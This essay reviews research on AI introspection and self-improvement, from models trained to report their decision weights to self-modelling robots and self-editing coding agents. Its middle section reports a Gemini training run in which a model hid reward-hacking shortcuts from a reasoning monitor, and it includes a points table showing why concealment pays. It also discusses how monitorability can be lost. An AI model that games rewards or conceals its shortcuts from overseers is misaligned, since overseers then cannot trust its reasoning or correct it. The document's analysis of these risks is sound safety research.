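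| Question | If models repeat explanations | If capacity is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| How do the models say they add? | By the invented method, whatever their size | More accurately in larger models, if they earn the reward |
| Can rewarded models identify the disturbed route? | Yes, whatever their size | Small models can only by getting worse at sums |

If small models learned to identify the disturbed route without getting worse at sums, the likely reason ordinary models don't know how they add would be that training didn't reward them for knowing, rather than that they lacked the capacity. If these small models still claimed to count up from the larger number despite having better information, imitation would explain the false account.

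## Language models trained to report their own workings

Ordinary training rarely rewards a language model for knowing about its activations, just as natural selection may never have rewarded people for knowing about their neurons. Developers can supply that reward by *fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further on new examples. Researchers use fine-tuning to test whether models can learn to report their workings. If a modest number of examples is enough, lack of capacity probably wasn't what kept the models ignorant.

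### Learning to state decision weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) needed a fact about a model that common sense wouldn't reveal. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a flat. The flats differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The right choice was the flat with the higher weighted total.

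The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all. The examples never stated the weights. The researchers then worked out from new choices which weights each model was using, and asked the model to state them in separate conversations, where it couldn't see those choices. Finally, they trained the models on 50 examples of correct reports and tested them on the characters those examples left out.

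| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After 50 examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For GPT-4o, the stated weights accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights before the report training and 55% after it. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose choices the models had never learned. For these, the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each character would like, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. After training on reports for all the original characters, the correlation between stated and actual weights for the new ones rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

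This is a large gain from very few examples, and it brings the models within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people. But five weights per decision are coarse self-knowledge, and they don't describe the activations that produce a choice. Some of the gain may come from the models learning how to use the scale, such as when to give a negative number.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may have taught the models, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth correctly. An outsider who saw enough choices could also recover the weights, as the researchers did, so the experiment doesn't establish privileged access.

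### Describing features and predicting interventions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked models for much finer detail. In one task, the researchers inserted the numbers for an interpretable feature into the model's input as if they were a word, and the model had to describe the text that activates it. For a feature activated by "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".

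In another task, the model had to predict how replacing some of its activations would affect its answer. For example, if researchers swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of" while the model is completing "Paris is the capital of", the answer might change to Italy or stay the same. In the last task, the model had to predict whether removing a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question would change its answer.

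Li and colleagues got the right answers for the swaps and hints by running the experiments. For the features, they used descriptions that another language model had written, and a further model judged how closely each new description matched the existing one. The table gives average scores out of 100 for features and the percentage of fully correct answers for the other tasks.

| Question | Model explained | Explains itself | Different model explains it | Itself, without training |
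|---|---|---|---|---|
| What text activates this feature? | Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3-8B) | 40 |
| What does swapping activations do? | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 54% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5% |
| What does removing the hint do? | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 58% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint would affect its answer only 8.6% of the time, although it did so on about half the questions. Training largely corrected this mistake, which resembles that of the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had influenced them.

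The feature task took far more examples than the task about Macbeth's flats. The full set contained about 130,000 features per layer. With only 1,024 per layer, or roughly 32,000 in all, Llama reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own. Llama also did as well when the researchers left its weights unchanged and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, so describing its features took little additional capacity.

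The examples didn't have to be perfect either. Li and colleagues checked 100 descriptions that had scored zero and found that only about 27 were clear errors by the trained model. More often, the reference description was poor. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than", which the reference described as technical terms about computation and the trained model correctly described as comparisons and contrasts.

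Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, but their comparisons support a weaker conclusion, that similar models explain each other well. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of Llama 3.1, scored 77 on Llama 3.1's features, no worse than Llama 3.1 itself. Gemma 2 9B scored 43 on itself, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 57 on it. Song and colleagues had already shown that a test of privileged access must account for similarity between models.

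The model that gave the explanations was also a fine-tuned copy of the one it explained, which stayed fixed. In the feature and swap tasks, researchers gave the copy activations from the original. They didn't do this in the hint task, but the copy might have solved it by working out its answer with and without the hint. The training produced something closer to reading an instrument on demand than to continuous awareness of activations. Even so, it raised a model's score on questions about what its activations do from 5% to 64% without adding neurons, which is hard to explain if the model simply lacked room for the knowledge.

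### Accurate reports from learning to choose

In Plunkett's experiment, the models' reports had become fairly accurate before anyone trained them to report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how that happens in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-32B only on choices and periodically checked whether the model could state the five weights behind those choices.

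| Training step | Match between the model's weights and the intended ones | Match between its reports and its own weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. The accurate reports came after training on about 96,000 choices, at 32 per step, with no examples of reporting. The adapter was small. One of this kind adds only 65,536 weights, or 0.4%, to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

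Atkinson and colleagues found a likely reason for the delay by removing the adapter from one layer after another. In the later version of the model, the information about preferences was five or six layers nearer the start of the network. They suggest that the mechanism that puts preferences into words can use this information only if it arrives early enough in the forward pass.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. When they trained all 40, the model couldn't report its own workings accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from having fewer new weights. Qwen3-14B evidently had enough capacity, but normal training put the information where the rest of the network couldn't report it. The paddle-and-ball networks without an attention schema had a similar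 problem with the spotlight's position.

Size still mattered when Atkinson and colleagues trained every layer. Only the largest Qwen model began to report its new preferences accurately, while the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions ended up negatively correlated with their preferences. In Gemma 4, only the 31-billion-parameter model combined good choices with accurate reports, and only in some training runs. Accurate self-knowledge can therefore appear without being rewarded, but not reliably. The researchers also chose the settings for their main Qwen model partly because they led to accurate reports, which is itself a mild design pressure.

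To test whether accurate reports came from the information behind the choices, the researchers compared which adapter weights mattered for the reports and which mattered for the choices. They scored the similarity in 32 pairs of models, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The score averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. This is better evidence of introspection than accuracy alone, because a model could be right by coincidence. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't yet establish whether an individual model is introspecting.

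### When the reward is for saying the right thing

All these researchers had some way to check whether a report was true. Ordinary training more often rewards answers that a human or AI judge approves of, and the judge cannot check many answers about a model's internal states.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) examined how 115 models talk about themselves. In each of 4,595 conversations, the model had to choose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, write a response, and then describe what its thinking had been like. AI judges recorded whether the model denied having preferences or experiences.

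Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the later reflections. Of the 115 models, 84 issued denials no more than 25% of the time at both stages. Models with higher rates tended to come from particular companies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models issued denials 82–95% of the time at both stages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 issued them 5% of the time at first and 85% in the reflection. DeTure takes this clustering as evidence that companies train their models to deny having an inner life.

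That is plausible, since it would be strange if self-knowledge differed so sharply between companies' models. But DeTure inferred the training from the models' behaviour and didn't change it experimentally. The study measures whether a model's statements fit together, not whether they are true, and a model that chooses a writing prompt when asked may only be following instructions. It also used a single set of conversations, and the reflection questions cited research on introspection, which may have encouraged some answers. DeTure also claims that training models to deny experience will make them less honest about other things, but this hasn't been tested. A company that trained its models to claim rich feelings would create the same difficulty.

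Google has a clearer example, because researchers can check the behaviour involved. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words connected with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The proportion of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

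If shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The run was small and not part of any product. But in a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made it mention them less often.

To see why, suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and a model loses 2 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

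| What the model does | Points without the penalty | Points with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | −1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

With this penalty, the model earns more points by keeping quiet about shortcuts than by being honest. If the developer could also detect unmentioned shortcuts and deduct 2 points for each, honest work would earn more once the developer caught more than one in five. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever earns more points. Similarly, people become more overconfident when they can profit from persuading others.

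### Written reasoning as a record

The reasoning in Google's run is a *chain of thought*, the text that many recent models write before they answer. Writing it takes computation because each token needs another pass through the network. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 10-token answer generates about 200 times as many tokens as one that answers immediately.

Models write out their reasoning because it improves their answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that they can carry out complex, many-step reasoning only by writing it down. By the delivery robot's rule, the reasoning is worth the computation for the task alone, and the record is a by-product. The model also uses this text, whereas most programs don't use their own logs. Writing may also help a model describe itself. In a single test run, Atkinson and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's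 reports were poor during one stage of training but stayed comparatively accurate when the model could reason in writing.

But the text leaves out whatever the model works out within each forward pass. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), for example, the models tested needed written reasoning to do well on difficult medical diagnoses, but that reasoning almost never mentioned the patient's sex, which strongly influenced their answers.

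If better models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, they will also need the written record less, and it may shrink even if no one penalises what it contains.

Some developers are deliberately replacing models' written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) studies models that reason with a small number of internal states instead of words, which takes less computation but leaves no text to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

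This is the kind of saving that the argument from limited resources predicts, since keeping a readable record doesn't help a model that can work without one. The loss to overseers may be smaller than it seems. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had relied on a hint. The monitor's success depended more on the task and on how much access it had to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. But an overseer who has to read activations is relying on instruments rather than on the model's reports.

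### Why developers don't simply reward accuracy

Training a model to report accurately on itself takes few resources when someone already has the right answers. Fifty examples were enough to train reports of decision weights, and a small adapter was enough for reports of features. A full assessment would also have to include any harm to the model's other abilities, but nothing in these results suggests that reporting a few facts on request takes up much of a model's capacity.

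Getting the right answers to train on is harder. Plunkett and colleagues already knew them because they had made up the weights themselves. Li and colleagues had to run experiments inside the model or rely on descriptions that were often wrong, and they note that labelling features takes a lot of resources. For many questions people care about, such as why a model recommended one treatment over another, no method gives a dependable answer, including the one researchers used to find out how Claude adds.

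Developers could train models on questions they can check and hope that accuracy carries over to questions they can't. Plunkett and colleagues found that it carried over from Macbeth's choice of flats to Jean Valjean's choice of cereal, but those are the same kind of decision. They didn't test whether it extends to entirely different processes, such as taking a shortcut.

Rewarding what a model writes in its reasoning is risky, though it seems like an easier solution because the text is already there to grade. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that including a reasoning monitor in the reward can produce more capable and better-behaved models if training doesn't push too hard on it. Google's run shows the danger of this approach. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that even rewards for short or inoffensive reasoning could make it a less faithful record. The same could happen if developers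 repeatedly changed a model's training tasks in response to what a monitor found, since the versions they kept might be those whose reasoning revealed least.

A more promising approach is to train models without signalling which admissions are unwelcome. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes additional training that uses neither labels for bad behaviour nor feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. On three benchmarks, this training made a model's safety-related behaviour easier to predict from its reasoning. It also largely restored readable reasoning in models that had lost it, including some damaged when earlier researchers trained them under pressure from a monitor.

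Developers may have other reasons for caution. Li and colleagues warn that convincing self-descriptions could lead people to trust a model too much, and that a model that understands itself better might also be better at deception. They recommend checking important reports with experiments on the model. Such checks would keep the reward dependent on accuracy, but they would require the same outside measurements that self-reports were supposed to replace.

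## Robots and programs that repair or redesign themselves

An agent that repairs or redesigns itself has to change its own machinery, so it should benefit from knowing how that machinery works more than an agent that only delivers parcels or answers questions, which can ignore most of its workings. But a self-repairing agent may not need introspection to learn this, because it could also study itself as an engineer would.

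### A robot that works out its own shape

A walking robot with a broken leg could try movements until it found a new way to walk. This might take hundreds or thousands of attempts, each using time and energy. Josh Bongard, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that a planetary rover learning this way might damage itself further or "fall off a cliff".

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a robot that works out its own structure mostly in simulation. It has four legs, eight motorised joints, and sensors for the angles of its joints and the tilt of its body. It starts without a model of how its parts fit together. It makes an arbitrary movement, records how its body tilts, and generates 15 models of itself that might explain the result. It then searches for the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, makes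 that movement, and uses the result to improve the models.

Suppose that in one model the robot's limbs form a chain, and in another they all attach to a central body. If both models predict that bending a certain joint will tilt the robot by 10 degrees, bending it won't help the robot choose between them. If they predict 5 and 30 degrees for another joint, the tilt that results from bending that joint will be evidence against at least one model.

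After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, worked out that the leg was shorter, and planned a different gait. In 30 experiments with each method, the robot found the right layout more often through this process than through 16 random movements.

Each method used about 250,000 simulations, or more than 15,000 for every physical movement. The self-model took a lot of computation, but it replaced physical trials that would have used more time and energy and put the robot at risk. The argument from limited resources can therefore support having a fairly detailed self-model when the alternative is trial and error.

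The robot could measure how much its candidate models disagreed, though it had no blueprint to check them against. This disagreement correlated with the models' actual errors (0.43), so it roughly indicated how far the robot could trust what it had learned. The engineers also simplified the problem by considering only flat arrangements of eight limbs. After the damage, the robot kept the layout it had found and adjusted only the limb sizes.

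### Do complicated bodies benefit more?

In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a self-model is more useful to a robot with more joints. They simulated six robots and compared two programs that learned to move them from the same amount of experience. One program learned directly from that experience. The other used it to train a self-model that predicted how each action would change the robot's position and motion. It then practised using the self-model's predictions.

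For each robot, Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculated the percentage by which the second program outperformed the first. With 1,000 recorded states, the number of ways the robot's joints could move accounted for 90% of the variation in this improvement (R² = 0.90). But with only six robots, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for R² of roughly 0.36 to 0.99. The robots also differed in shape, so the result doesn't show that extra joints alone caused the difference.

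The researchers found an even larger improvement, 3,000%, in a real four-legged robot with 12 joints. But the robot without a self-model never managed to walk forward, so almost any successful gait would be a huge percentage improvement.

A self-model helps here because the program can practise with it many times without collecting more data. The advantage was greatest when data were scarce, so it might largely disappear for a robot that could practise safely and quickly in the real world. The same self-model also let the program learn to jump, without any new data, when the researchers rewarded upward instead of forward movement.

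### Where models of the body stop

These self-models are detailed in some ways, but they cover only the body. The self-model in Kwiatkowski's study represents the positions and speeds of the joints and the robot's velocity and tilt, but omits the wiring of the motors and the network that controls its movement. Bongard's robot could detect that its leg was shorter, but could not identify which part of its software had planned its gait.

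Walking robots often use even simpler models. One common model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, with all its weight at a single point on top of a weightless leg. In 2018, Jared Di Carlo and colleagues controlled a four-legged robot, MIT's Cheetah 3, by treating it as a single rigid block and ignoring the weight of its legs, about a tenth of the total. In less than a millisecond, the controller could plan the forces on the robot's feet up to half a second ahead, and the robot reached 3 metres per second. The controller needed the geometry of the legs only to turn the planned forces into motor commands.

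Engineers simplify a robot's model of itself because planning with a detailed model can take too long. In 2012, Yuval Tassa, Tom Erez and Emanuel Todorov used the same planning method for several simulated bodies. It could control a one-legged hopper in real time, but it took seven seconds to plan one second of movement for a full humanoid, which would usually fall over before the plan was finished. This comparison doesn't show how much performance a humanoid would lose by using a simpler model of itself.

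Faster computers and better methods have since let some robots plan in real time with models of their whole bodies, which is consistent with the delivery robot's rule.

### A program that must prove each change will help

A program can redesign itself more thoroughly than a robot can, because it can rewrite the instructions that control it. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that may change any part of its software, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

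The program starts with an ordinary method for solving problems and a second method that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its goal. From these it tries to prove that switching to some new code now would achieve its goal better than continuing to run the old code, and it switches if it finds a proof.

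If the program kept running its old code, it would go on searching for other changes. A proof that switching is better than keeping the old code therefore also proves that the program shouldn't wait for a better change. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best one available if the axioms are consistent. A change could still do harm if the axioms describe the hardware or the environment wrongly.

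The program can justify a change without calculating exactly how much the change would help. Suppose it has a billion steps left and will use half of them to search for proofs. A change that takes a million steps to make and doubles the speed of the search would save nearly 250 million steps, so the program only needs to prove that the change would work.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is about as close as anyone has come to designing an agent with complete access to its own workings. Schmidhuber calls it "self-aware" in the sense that all its behaviour is open to introspection, but some of its current states are still hard to observe. For example, the hardware's record of which instruction comes next changes while the program is reading it. The hardware could save a copy at regular intervals, or the program could sometimes work out the value from its code.

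Even this program doesn't keep every detail of itself in use. It retrieves an axiom about its code when a proof needs one. It might also discard most of its self-knowledge. If the best possible strategy were to press the same lever forever, as quickly as possible, the program might delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, after proving that the deletion would leave it better off.

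The larger difficulty is finding the proofs. Schmidhuber accepts that the program must ignore any improvement it can't prove with the time and memory it has. For example, a new tool for searching files might help an AI system, but proving that it would help requires proving how the system's language model will respond to the tool. Nobody knows how to prove such things about a large neural network.

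### A program that tests its changes instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proofs with experiments. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent reads records of its own performance on programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and edits its program to create a new version. The new version then attempts some of the tasks.

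The system keeps every version that can still edit code, even if its score falls, because a poor version may lead to a better one later. It is more likely to build on versions with high scores and few descendants. In the main experiment, scores fell twice along the line of versions that led to the best agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent had much better tools and methods. For example, it could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and it made several attempts at a problem and used a language model to choose the best one. The table shows its scores on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

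| Test | Language model | First version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agent made these improvements using its source code and its test results, which a human programmer could also have read. It did not examine the language model's activations. Theoretical self-knowledge of this kind was enough to more than double the scores on both tests.

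The system created its best SWE-bench agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the same program also improved the other two models. Most of the useful changes therefore can't have depended on hidden facts about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The improvement ranged from 10 percentage points to about 40, so facts about the model still mattered, and the researchers found out how much by running tests.

The experiment left much of the system fixed, since the agent couldn't retrain its language model or alter the procedure that chose which versions to build on. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine takes into account how productive an agent's descendants are, not just the agent's own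 score.

Testing also takes a lot of resources. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. If the agent had known enough about itself to predict which changes would fail, it could have skipped some of the tests, much as Bongard's robot avoided most physical trials. Detailed self-knowledge would then be worth the resources saved by skipping those tests.

### A network that experiments on itself

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (August 2026), Tomaszewski tested whether a system could learn to make such predictions. He built small networks with 24 components whose roles he knew but did not give to the learning program. Some components were critical, some formed redundant pairs in which either component could do the job alone, and some worked only as a pair.

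The program switched off each component in turn, then some pairs of components, and measured how much the network's output changed. From these results it learned to predict the effect of switching off pairs it hadn't tested. Its average error was 0.0335 after it had tested 4 pairs and 0.0148 after it had tested 56, about a fifth of the 276 possible pairs.

Tomaszewski then had the program choose which of six untested pairs to switch off to change the output as little as possible. A score of 0 means it made the best choice, and 1 the worst. He compared the learned self-model with a simple rule that adds the effects of switching off each component on its own.

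| Type of decision | Learned self-model | Adding single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Involving redundant pairs | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Involving pairs that only work together | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Other pairs | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Random choices scored 0.38, so the self-model was useful. It was very good at avoiding redundant pairs, which look harmless until both components are off. But the simple rule did much better on ordinary pairs, and the difference between their overall averages was small enough to be due to chance. More detailed self-knowledge helped only where the simple summary left out something that mattered.

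Tomaszewski also let image-recognition networks use a learned self-model to choose which of their parts to duplicate, to make them cope better with damage. With pictures of clothing, their accuracy after damage was 0.55 percentage points higher than when they chose only from repairs they had tried out. With a more varied set of photographs, 82 runs showed no detectable advantage. In those runs, networks trained with *dropout*, a standard method that switches off random units during training, did 4.4 percentage points better than those with self-models. An engineer can sometimes make a system robust more easily than the system can learn to repair itself.

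The knowledge in these experiments wasn't introspective in any strong sense. A separate learning program made the predictions in the 24-component networks, and an outside researcher who could switch off the same components could have used that program too. Tomaszewski says that "self-knowledge" here doesn't imply privileged access.

### Is there a threshold for self-improvement?

A proposal from July 2026 gives introspection a much larger role. It starts from a question the mathematician John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s about how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He thought machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines more complex than themselves.

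In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold. They think an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. Below this threshold, they expect improvements to stall or errors to build up.

They prove several results about formal programs:

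- A program can contain a description of itself, simulate itself for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and produce a changed version.
- Through a series of such changes, it can turn itself into any other program.
- A finite, self-contained program that can make any chosen change to itself must contain a complete description of itself.
- No program can decide in every case whether a change to a program would be an improvement.

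The third result comes closest to showing that self-improvement requires detailed self-knowledge, but it depends on strong assumptions. One is that every change produces a complete new copy of the program. A program that can change one line in place doesn't need to reproduce the others.

"Self-contained" also means that nothing outside the program supplies its code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that a program given its code from outside doesn't need the internal description, but they don't count its improvement as autonomous. This seems too strict, because every program already depends on a computer to run it, and letting it read the file that contains its code adds very little to that dependence.

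The last result is a reason to test changes, since even a complete self-description doesn't always show which changes will help. Schmidhuber thinks such results matter less in practice, because a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. But he accepts that a machine may be unable to prove that a change is useful even when it is.

None of these results shows that current AI systems face a threshold. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang did no new experiments. They cite evidence that language models often stop improving after a few rounds of criticising their own answers, as their conjecture predicts. But they also report that models correct themselves poorly without outside feedback. Training models repeatedly on their own output can also make them worse, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that this would happen even to a system with a perfect self-model.

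### Learning about oneself from the outside

The remaining objection to the argument from limited resources is that agents will need detailed self-knowledge once they start to redesign themselves. They probably will, but they may not need detailed introspection to get it. An AI agent could gain theoretical self-knowledge by reading its code, running experiments and using the instruments that researchers have built.

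An agent can often copy itself and experiment on the copy, which a neuroscientist studying her own brain can't do. Suppose the delivery robot redesigns its software once every 100,000 decisions. Tracking one extra detail all the time would use 20,000 units between redesigns. If a set of experiments on a copy uses 1,000 units, the robot could run 20 sets with the same resources. It could also save the results in a file and ignore them until the next redesign.

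Some AI systems are already good at this kind of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 experts. People can't introspect on the AI systems they study, so choosing good experiments evidently doesn't require that ability. But the comparison doesn't show whether introspection would have made the model even more efficient.

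Outside methods such as experiments are less useful when something goes wrong quickly. A robot whose motor is overheating needs a temperature reading before the motor burns out. Agents that repair themselves will still need simple internal signals like the delivery robot's alarm. Bongard's robot, for instance, could start modelling its body again when its sensors gave unexpected readings.

Outside methods are also limited by what researchers understand. Researchers often can't explain a language model's answer even with a complete copy of its weights. Trained self-reports might help an agent decide which experiments to run. The tests on Qwen showed that a model can learn to predict the effects of changes to its activations, and that a different model can learn to predict them less accurately. To find out whether such reports are worth the resources, researchers could give three copies of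 an agent the same computing budget for redesigning themselves. One would consult its self-reports, another would consult a different model's predictions, and the third would have neither. If the first copy improved fastest, detailed introspection would have a use that code and experiments couldn't fully replace.
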